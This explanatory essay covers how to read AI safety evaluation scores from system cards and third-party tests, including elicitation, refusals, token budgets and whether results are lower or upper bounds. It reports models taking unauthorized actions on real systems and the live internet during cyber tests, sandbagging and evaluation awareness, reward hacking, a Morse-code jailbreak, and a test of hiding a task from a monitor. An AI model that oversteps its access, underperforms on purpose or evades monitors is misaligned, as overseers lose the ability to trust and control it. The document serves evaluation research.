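# Best-case, typical and worst-case readings of published AI safety evaluations

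## What it means for an evaluation result to be a lower bound, a typical value or an upper bound

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and they publish many of the results. Most appear in a system card, the document a developer releases with a new model to describe its safety tests (some developers call it a model card or a model report). Others come from third-party evaluations, which outside organizations run on the same models. Although most results are percentages, they aren't interchangeable, because some understate the danger a model poses, some overstate it, and some estimate what happens in ordinary use.

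A single document can mix these readings. In the dangerous capabilities chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better prompting, further training or longer runs could draw out more. Those results are therefore probably too low. In the same chapter, OpenAI says that Astra refused some of the biology questions and that it counted those refusals as correct answers to get "a conservative upper bound on performance", which makes that score deliberately high. For the results on harmful requests, OpenAI built the test around conversations its existing models handled badly, and it notes that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

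People base decisions on these numbers. At OpenAI, an internal report on Astra's safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group, and the leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that under the EU's code of practice for AI, a developer must keep assessing and mitigating a model's risks until all of them are acceptable. Firms that build on a model also use the list of known weaknesses in its card to choose their own protections, as *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes.

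These readers also get evidence from outside testers. Those who contributed to the Astra card include the UK government's AI Security Institute and private organizations such as Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. For example, OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions from SecureBio about virology experiments. Each question had four to ten statements, and Astra earned credit only if it selected all the true statements and no false ones. Developers often compare such a score with an indicative threshold, the score at which they treat the result as a sign of dangerous capability. Another common result is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human.

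A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when left to choose. In one OpenAI evaluation, the model gets a task that calls for a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. Nobody asks the model to hide the failure, and the testers count how often its final answer doesn't mention it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes propensities as tendencies that emerge without anyone explicitly teaching them.

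A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and other protections prevent misuse. OpenAI tested the model Astra with automated attackers that could read its answers and change tactics over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Testers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. Sometimes the rate is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attacks succeeds, which gives a higher number.

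*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) ties capability to the hazards a system could pose, and propensity to the likelihood that its capabilities will cause harm. A score meant to measure one can also depend on the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate people. Anyone who treats its persuasion score as a measure of ability alone will underestimate that ability.

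### The reported number and the target quantity

The target quantity is what the reader wants to know, such as the rate of harmful answers in real use or the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the model. The reported number is the result of one test. According to Kaur, that number depends on the model, the procedure for drawing out the behavior, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the number even if the model stays the same.

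Some gap between what an evaluation measures and the real-world risk is unavoidable. As a CSET explainer on safety evaluations points out, nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so testers measure stand-ins, such as whether the model can supply accurate laboratory information. It is a mistake to ignore that gap when interpreting the results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79% of them reduce safety to a pass/fail rate and treat the observed frequency as if it were a real probability.

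A result's direction is whether the target quantity is probably higher than the reported number, lower than it, or about equal to it. The target is at least as large as a lower bound and no larger than an upper bound. A typical-case estimate is meant to reflect ordinary use and may be too high or too low. The best basis for one is representative traffic, a sample of conversations or tasks meant to match what users do. OpenAI attempted something like this for Astra by rerunning old coding tasks from its own staff, but cautioned that internal use differs from external use.

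"Best case" and "worst case" refer to danger, not to the score. A lower bound on danger is a best-case reading, because the danger is at least that high, and an upper bound is a worst-case reading. Tables in system cards often score safety instead, so a higher number means less danger. Many tables in the Astra card, for example, are marked "higher is better" because they report the share of safe responses. Suppose such a table shows 92% on deliberately hard prompts. Ordinary prompts are easier, so in ordinary use the safe share is probably above 92% and the unsafe share below 8%. The result is therefore a lower bound on the safe share, which makes it an upper bound on danger.

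The note "lower is better" can also mislead. OpenAI puts it on a table of harmful actions in workplace software, where a low number means less danger. OpenAI also puts it on a test of predicting how bacteria-infecting viruses will mutate. That test measures prediction error, so a low number means a more capable model and, if anything, more danger. It is safest to restate every result as an amount of danger before asking whether it is too high or too low.

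### Common distortions and their signs

A distortion is anything in the test that makes the reported number differ from the target quantity. In the table below, a minus sign means the test makes the danger look smaller than it is, and a plus sign means it makes the danger look larger.

| Distortion | What happens | Usual sign |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The tester's prompts, tools, budget or training fail to draw out the model's best performance | Minus |
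| Refusals | In a capability test, the model declines questions it could have answered | Minus; plus if the tester counts every refusal as a success |
| Contamination | The model has already met the test's questions or answers | Plus in a capability test |
| Reward hacking | The model gets a high score through a shortcut that does not show the ability in question | Plus in a capability test |
| Hard-case selection | The tester picks prompts on which models tend to fail | Plus, if the target is ordinary use |
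| Missing safeguards | The tester switches off filters and monitors that protect the real product | Plus, if the target is misuse of the product |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognizes or suspects that it is in a test, and may behave better or underperform on purpose (sandbagging) | Usually minus; plus if it grows careless because it thinks nothing is real |

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get the best out of a model, and a large part of it goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and retries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it in a simpler one. Safeguard tests have the same weakness when the testers don't think of the right attack. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety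 Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories to the EU's code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The results are still lower bounds on what a model can do, but they should be closer to its true capability.

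Whether a distortion overstates or understates the danger depends on what the result is used to estimate. Hard prompts overstate the danger of ordinary use, but the same prompts may be too easy to show how the model holds up against a determined attacker. Contamination overstates the danger when it inflates a capability score, but understates it in a safeguard test, because a model that has trained on a particular set of attacks will look more robust than it is. OpenAI guarded against this in its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) by taking half of them from an attacker program that had not been used to generate the training data.

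### Combining several distortions

Most results suffer from more than one distortion. The rule is to define the target quantity, list every known distortion and note whether each one raises or lowers the result. If they all lower it, the result can be read as a lower bound on the target, and if they all raise it, as an upper bound. If they conflict and nobody knows their sizes, the result should be labelled "direction unknown".

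Medicine has a precedent in RoB 2, a tool for reviewing clinical trials that Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) describe in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*. Reviewers assess five sources of bias and can also judge which way the bias probably runs, both for each source and for the result overall. Reviewers without a clear rationale should not guess and can leave the answer blank. In *Applying the ROBINS-I tool to natural experiments*, which tried out a related tool on public health studies, the assessors agreed that they could not state a direction.

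In an invented example, a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The tester allowed it only a small computing budget, which lowers the score, but solutions to some of the tasks were on the public web, which raises it. The 40% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the model's skill. The tester then drops every task with a public solution, and the model solves 34% of the rest. The only remaining distortion is the small budget, which lowers the score, so 34% is a reasonable lower bound for tasks of that kind.

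OpenAI's lower-bound warning covers its whole capabilities assessment of Astra, including the cybersecurity tests, yet OpenAI believes that Astra's score on one of those tests, ExploitBench, may be inflated. ExploitBench asks a model to exploit known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from memory and exploited that instead. So the lower-bound label doesn't fit this score, at least for a reader who wants to know how well Astra exploits unfamiliar flaws. To address this, OpenAI built a second version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

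Biases that push a score in opposite directions are less of a problem when someone can estimate their sizes. Suppose, for the 40% result, that a larger budget would add between 5 and 20 points and that public solutions had added between 2 and 4. The corrected score then lies between 41% (40 + 5 − 4) and 58% (40 + 20 − 2), so 40% is a lower bound. *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes a fuller version of this method used in epidemiology. Researchers set a plausible range for each bias, from expert knowledge and validation studies, and then draw from those ranges thousands of times to see what the estimates would have been without the biases, so the corrected estimates are only as reliable as the ranges.

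### Strict bounds, biased estimates and confidence intervals

A few bounds are strict because arithmetic guarantees them. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15. If it had answered every question in that run, it would have scored between 60 and 75. These bounds apply only to the score on these questions with this setup. An expert user with better tools might get correct answers to some of the 25 questions the model got wrong, which could raise the score above 75. OpenAI can therefore refer to an upper bound and a lower bound in the same chapter without contradicting itself, since the upper bound allows for refusals and the lower bound for better elicitation.

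Most published "bounds" are estimates that probably err in one direction. A capability score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine, which evaluators need to check. In its playbook, OpenAI wants evaluators to call a result a lower-bound estimate when they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible and performance is still improving. This convention is sensible, but it relies on judgment, and the label can be wrong if a distortion the evaluators did not list inflates the score.

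A confidence interval shows how far a result might have moved by chance if the tester had drawn a different sample of the same kind, which is a separate matter from whether the result is a lower bound, a typical value or an upper bound. In *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, a guide for reviewers of environmental research, Frampton, Whaley and colleagues (2022) distinguish random error, which scatters results around the true value, from systematic error, which shifts them all in one direction. Confidence intervals capture only random error, and Frampton and colleagues warn that a narrow one can give a false sense of validity.

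Suppose a model solves 600 of 2,000 tasks, or 30%, in a bare-bones harness but would solve 55% in a good one. The 95% confidence interval around the 30% score runs from 28% to 32%. If the evaluation is meant to estimate what the model can do in a good harness, the top of that interval is 23 points too low. With 8,000 tasks and the same score, the interval would narrow to between 29% and 31%, and its top would be 24 points too low.

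*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among Indian adults in 2021 with the official count. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 but did not draw its respondents at random, and it overstated uptake by 37 percentage points on average. The other, a designed survey with a median sample of 2,700, was off by 14 points.

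The width of an interval depends on the quantity being estimated. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for the second is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were chosen for the benchmark. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider universe. Neither interval accounts for the effect of a weak harness.

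## Finding the claim a result supports and the bound that claim needs

The conclusion a reader wants to draw determines whether they need a lower bound, an upper bound or a typical value. Before studying the number, it helps to write down the claim it is meant to support, the decision that rests on that claim, and whether overestimating or underestimating would do more harm. For example, a company might plan to release a model without biology filters because the model did badly on a biology test. The claim is that the model would give an attacker little help, and the more harmful mistake would be to underestimate that help. A score that probably understates the model's ability is therefore weak support for leaving out the filters, however carefully the testers worked.

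Suppose a danger of 50% or more would change a decision. A lower bound of 60% shows that the danger has passed that level. A lower bound cannot rule the danger out, because "at least 20%" could mean 20% or 90%. Ruling it out requires an upper bound below 50%. Planning for ordinary use, such as deciding how many people should review flagged conversations, requires a typical value, because a company will hire too many reviewers if it plans for the worst case and too few if it plans for the best.

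| Claim | What it needs | What does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger has reached the level of concern | A lower bound at or above that level | An upper bound, however high |
| The danger is below the level of concern | An upper bound below that level | A lower bound, however low |
| Ordinary use will cause about this much trouble | A typical value, ideally from representative traffic | Either bound alone |

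When the right kind of evidence is missing, what a developer should assume also depends on which mistake would do more harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, says it is hard to determine with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore treats the model as if it could, and applies the matching protections. An unnecessary filter blocks some harmless questions, but a missing one could contribute to mass deaths, so a developer that can't rule out a danger of that size should act as though it were real.

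### One score, three readers

Fable 5.1 is the public version and has extra filters. Mythos 5.1 has fewer filters and is available only to vetted users. With all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts (98%) on a test built from Firefox crashes. The testers gave the model the crashes as a starting point and left out some of the browser's defenses.

A release committee has to decide whether the model needs filters before the public can use it. The relevant claim is that the unfiltered model is good at writing exploits. A lower bound is enough to support that claim, so it hardly matters that better elicitation might raise the 98% result slightly. Anthropic added filters because of the model's strong results on its cybersecurity tests. The committee also has to decide whether the filtered version is safe to release. The claim that it is safe needs an upper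 bound on what attackers can get past the filters, and a test with the filters off can't supply a useful one.

A regulator might want to check whether Mythos 5.1 belongs in the lower of Anthropic's two risk tiers for cyberattacks, where Anthropic has put it. That tier covers models that still need human input to complete large operations. The regulator would need an upper bound on the model's ability to run a whole operation alone to confirm the tier, or a lower bound to overturn it. The 98% result provides neither, because writing an exploit from a supplied crash is only one part of an operation, and the missing defenses made that part easier.

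A business buyer wants a typical value for the product on sale, which is Fable 5.1. On most interfaces, when the filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, and publishes no separate capability scores for it. A buyer who applied the 98% to Fable 5.1 would probably overestimate both its usefulness for security work and the danger of giving it to staff. The results for Opus 4.8 and the rate at which the filters block legitimate work are a better guide.

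### Whether an evaluation can rule a danger out

The release committee's second claim is the hardest to support, and some researchers think evaluations can't support claims of that kind at all. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task is able to do it, but a failure may be due to the prompt, the tools or the training, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the model's best performance.

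In the original test for CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error. Naptime then ran the same model in a better harness, where it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating the original 5% as an upper bound would have understated what the model could do in a single attempt by 66 percentage points.

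Failures on a set of narrow tests don't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that barely fails at every part of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material in its prompt. Evaluators can also test only for threats they have thought of. Even a lower bound is limited to tasks like those tested. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test should do about as well on similar questions, but real attacks are not a sample from that test.

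Barnett and Thiergart concede an important exception to this argument. To assess misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, and don't need to find everything a model could do. They may have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators met this condition in 2024, since evaluators were probably overlooking threats and failing to bring out the models' full capabilities. Evaluators also lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a hostile state may have better experts.

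Nobody can measure an upper bound directly, but a developer can argue for one from strong elicitation, a test easier than the real task, and a safety margin. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, and divides the process of finding one into four steps. Each step needs an assumption, and the bound fails if any of these assumptions is false.

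| Step | What the developer does | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Specify a risk metric | Chooses what to measure, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code per month | The metric covers the harm that matters and leaves out no important route to it |
| Construct a proxy task | Builds a test that resembles the dangerous task or includes easier parts of it | Anyone who could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy |
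| Elicit capabilities | Pushes the model toward its best performance on the proxy | No attacker, and no model acting on its own, would do better by more than the margin allows |
| Extrapolate | Uses the proxy result to estimate a bound on the risk metric | Real conditions add no more to the danger than the developer has allowed for |

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to show that a model would succeed in fewer than 10% of attempts at a complete attack. Every such attack depends on one laboratory step, which the model gets right 3% of the time after strong elicitation. An attack can't succeed more often than a step it depends on, so its success rate is at most 3%, as long as attackers are no better at elicitation than the testers. If attackers might do twice as well, the upper bound rises to 6% and the claim still holds. But if the testers underestimated the success rate by a factor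 of about 14, as the original testers of GPT-4 Turbo did, the bound is above 40% and the result no longer supports the claim.

The size of the margin needs its own evidence, such as how much the score rose in the last few rounds of elicitation. The laboratory step must also be one that attackers can't skip, because a low score on making the material proves very little if they can buy it finished.

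Anthropic makes an argument of this kind about whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its research staff. In a test called CoBench, the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. This is only part of a researcher's job, so Anthropic thinks a model able to do the whole job would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The form of the argument is sound, but the 85% is Anthropic's own judgment. The test may also have slightly understated the model's ability, because the model tended to run shorter investigations than other models on the same budget, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected the score much. The result applies only to full replacement. A model could speed up research a great deal without replacing anyone, and Anthropic assesses that possibility separately.

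The reply works, but its upper bound is conditional. The bound holds only against attackers whose capability exceeds the testers' by no more than the margin, and only until someone finds a better method. It is much less convincing for a model that might be pursuing its own aims. Such a model could underperform on purpose during the test, or later use abilities that no tester drew out, so the elicitation assumption would depend on the model not having such aims, which is what is in doubt.

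### Whether company reports make the argument

In 2025, reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often gave strong scores and a reassuring verdict without explaining how the scores supported the verdict. OpenAI judged that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. Its model o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why those results fell short of the danger level or what results would have changed its verdict. Google DeepMind reached a similar verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro and published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

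The cybersecurity results had the same problem. OpenAI maintained that its models could not solve professional-level hacking challenges often enough to be dangerous, but it did not define "enough", and its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. The scores were already high and were only lower bounds, yet the companies used them to support a claim that needs an upper bound. Some may have been well below what the models could do. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

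The 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 is considerably better on this point. Anthropic set 0.80 as the score it would consider notable on two long virology tasks. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, which Anthropic took as evidence that it may be able to help with known weapons. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic considers whether the model could stand in for scarce experts. It calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for deciding this, and bases its negative conclusion on weaknesses that human testers observed. The model rarely had original ideas, accepted weak plans too readily, sometimes misrepresented published findings and presented guesses as firm estimates. Better prompts and tools reduced some of these weaknesses, but the model still lacked original ideas.

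A claim that the model can't replace an expert needs an upper bound on its ability. But the human testers generally used an earlier version without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that this version has more pronounced weaknesses than the finished model. If so, the testing understated what the finished model can do, which weakens the case for ruling out the danger. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence.

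In another test from the card, on running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to show differences between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Those are fair reasons not to treat the danger as proven, but they are not evidence that the model falls below the tier, so the result gives someone deciding on safeguards no upper bound on the risk.

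Outside reviewers have found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the company's February 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Some of the evidence came from a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. A claim can be true even when the published results don't support it, so a gap in a report's evidence doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

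### How a rating loses its direction

A report's summary and overall rating may not be careful about direction, even when the body is. Anthropic gives a verbal rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that its developer would consider clearly objectionable. In February 2026, it rated this risk as "Very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, and in April as "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was reporting that the risk had gone up, but anyone who kept only the words "very low" would have seen no change.

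The system card for two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, at first rated their alignment risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25 to match the body. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, but in August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low".

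The reason was a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases, after a faulty setup gave them internet access. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately run all of these models without cyber safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that the faulty setup had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when it looked back after similar trouble at OpenAI. This matters because Anthropic's case for low risk relies partly on its ability to notice when a model misbehaves.

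In the body of the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it raised the rating to reflect increased uncertainty, "even though we believed our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation". The card's executive summary gives the new rating and mentions the uncertainty, but leaves out the part about the arguments. A reader of the summary could easily assume that Anthropic's best estimate of the risk had gone up.

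The incidents were new evidence, but mainly about how far to trust Anthropic's tests and monitoring. Two press reports differed on what had changed, and neither was quite right. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that the company had raised its "broad estimate" of the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributed the change to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

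The August rating of "low" is best read as an estimate with an allowance for error. The earlier "very low" seems to have been closer to a plain best estimate, so the August rating is more cautious, and the change between the two doesn't measure how much the risk grew. The August rating also isn't an upper bound, because Anthropic attaches no number to "low" and some of the limitations it lists would make the true risk higher. For example, models might be better at evading oversight than the company believes, or might recognize tests more often.

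However, thezvi points out that Anthropic rates one component of the risk, from people or AI systems deliberately making a model misaligned, as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating should have been at least "low" even without any allowance for uncertainty. On that reading, "low" would be a best estimate after all, and "very low" would fit only the risk from misalignment that arises by accident.

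A rating this broad can also stay the same while the evidence behind it changes. On a test of carrying out a hidden task without alerting a monitor, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, the previous best. Anthropic had since strengthened its own monitoring and judged that the new model was not significantly more able to undermine it, so the rating remained "low". That judgment may well be right, but the rating is too coarse to show whether models are getting harder to oversee, so comparing test results from one card to the next is a better guide.

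## Reading dangerous-capability scores

Six checks cover most of what can distort a capability score: which version of the model the testers used, which harness they ran it in, how large a budget they allowed, how many attempts counted, how they scored refusals, and whether the model had already seen the test material.

### Model version and harness

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so the tested version (a checkpoint) may differ from the one people use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack. The newer checkpoint completed a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Both checkpoints had the same model name, so anyone who had seen only the earlier results would have thought the model still couldn't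 complete that range.

The harness can matter just as much on long tasks. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long session as it grows. OpenAI now asks outside testers to run its models at least once in Codex, the coding tool that many users will have, because a stripped-down interface can hide abilities those users would see.

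A harness can also change how often a model refuses. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks in two harnesses, Pi and Claude Code. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. The earlier Claude Opus 5 had usually refused more often in Claude Code, so testers can't assume that the harness that worked best for an earlier model will work best for a new one.

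### Budget

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (small chunks of text) that a model may read and write during a task. OpenAI notes in its playbook that raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens in one AISI cyber range improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest cap, so even that result is a lower bound.

When an evaluation sets a low token cap, the first successes it misses are on the hardest tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled human would need. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of short hacking challenges only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A longer cyber range called The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. These long tasks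 also most resemble a serious attack.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 25%, this model would cross it at around 26 million tokens, and a test capped at 2 million would not show this.

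The straight line summarizes many tasks and may not hold far beyond the tested range. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find the same trend in averages but argue that it is better understood task by task.

An attacker could afford these budgets, so a success rate that looks low in a table may still be good enough for a criminal. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If 30% of $10 runs succeed, each success costs about $33. At a 5% success rate, each would cost $200.

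McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues give a simple test for whether a curve of score against token budget has flattened in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then divide by log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. The result is the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add at the current slope, and they count anything under 1 point as weak growth. Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. The slope is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the score is clearly still rising. Growth would count as weak if the last doubling had added less than about 0.3 points.

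By this rule, all ten models that took AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Other tests were much less sensitive to the token budget. Raising the usual budget far higher added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so tests with a small fixed budget may understate the newest models' capabilities the most.

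A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a limit on turns, a timeout or poor handling of long sessions can also flatten the curve. High token use doesn't show skill either. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on a benchmark of security investigations with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. Because this comparison is between different models, it doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with more tokens.

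### Number of attempts

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@4 is the share that it solves at least once in four attempts, so it can't be lower than pass@1 and is often much higher. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.2% at pass@4 and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68.7%.

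A model with a 25% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would fail all four attempts 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the time, so its pass@4 would be about 68%, almost exactly Sol's score. Sol's pass@1 could also be far higher than 25%, and would equal its pass@4 if Sol always solved the same challenges and always failed the others. The same arithmetic puts Astra's pass@1 between about 70% and 99%. OpenAI also reports pass@1 for this test, and it is worth looking for wherever a document leads with the larger number.

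In a test by the security company Irregular, Astra solved nine of ten long hacking scenarios (90%) at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Which number to use depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone looking for flaws in downloaded source code can keep trying and needs only one success, so the 90% figure better reflects the risk. The 59% figure is a better guide for an attacker inside a live network, who may lose access after one failure that defenders notice.

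Extra attempts help most when somebody can tell which one worked. Someone testing an exploit can see whether it runs, but a novice with four different answers to a laboratory problem may have no way to pick the right one. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, and counted the best. The extra submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they didn't. Even the smaller gain depended on the testers picking out the correct answer afterwards, so a best-of-several score in biology may overstate how much help a user without expertise would get.

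### Refusals

OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to help judge whether Astra had reached OpenAI's High level in biology, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The raw scores, adjusted scores and thresholds in the table are OpenAI's. The "refusals excluded" column is calculated from those scores, on the assumption that no refused question earned credit in the raw score.

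| Test | Raw score (refusals count as failures) | Refusals excluded | Refusal-adjusted score (refusals count as successes) | Indicative threshold | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% | Yes, on any count |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% | No, on any count |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% | Not on the raw score |
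| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% | Yes, on any count |

The gap between the raw and adjusted scores is the refusal rate. On the virology test it is 63.11 − 55.78, or 7.33 points, so Astra answered 92.67% of the questions. Its score with refusals excluded is 55.78 ÷ 92.67, or 60.2%. On any test, this score lies between the raw and adjusted scores, or equals both if there were no refusals.

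Only the verdict on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of people who have done the work, depends on the adjustment. Astra's scores on that 60-question test correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers, and the threshold was 48 right answers. To reach it, Astra would have had to answer at least 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. Random guessing among the four choices would get about 4 right. If Astra did as well on them as on the questions it answered, it would get about 14 right. The adjusted verdict is therefore probably correct, although it relies on answers Astra didn't give.

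The thresholds also vary in difficulty. For three of the tests, OpenAI used the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the tacit knowledge test, it used the most common answer among a group of experts, which tends to be better than what most of them would manage alone. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be too easy to distinguish between strong models, and may retire both.

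#### An upper bound on the score, but not on the capability

Astra scores 45.37% (49 of 108 questions) on ProtocolQA, which asks why a laboratory procedure went wrong, if every refusal is counted as a success. This suggests that Astra falls short of the 54% threshold under any assumptions.

But the adjustment still counts the other 59 questions as wrong. Astra needed 59 right answers to pass, so a better prompt, a search tool or a few more attempts would only have to correct 10 of the wrong ones. The 45.37% is an upper bound on the score in this run and a poor guide to the score in a better one. Even for this run, the bound holds only if OpenAI's automatic checks caught every refusal. If Astra avoided a question with a vague answer and the checks missed it, that question counts as wrong.

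Adjusted scores are also a poor measure of progress from one model to the next, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI says Astra refused noticeably more often on some of these tests than earlier models, and it attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. Someone who charted the adjusted scores over time could mistake more refusals for more skill.

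#### Leaving refusals out

SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, also tested Astra and reported a score of 57.8%, excluding refusals. The comparable figure from OpenAI's run is the 60.2% in the table, which also excludes refusals, not the 55.78% or the 63.11%. If Astra refused 7.33% of the questions in SecureBio's run, as it did in OpenAI's, its score there would be 53.6% with refusals counted as failures (57.8% of 92.67%) and 60.9% with refusals counted as successes (53.6% + 7.33%).

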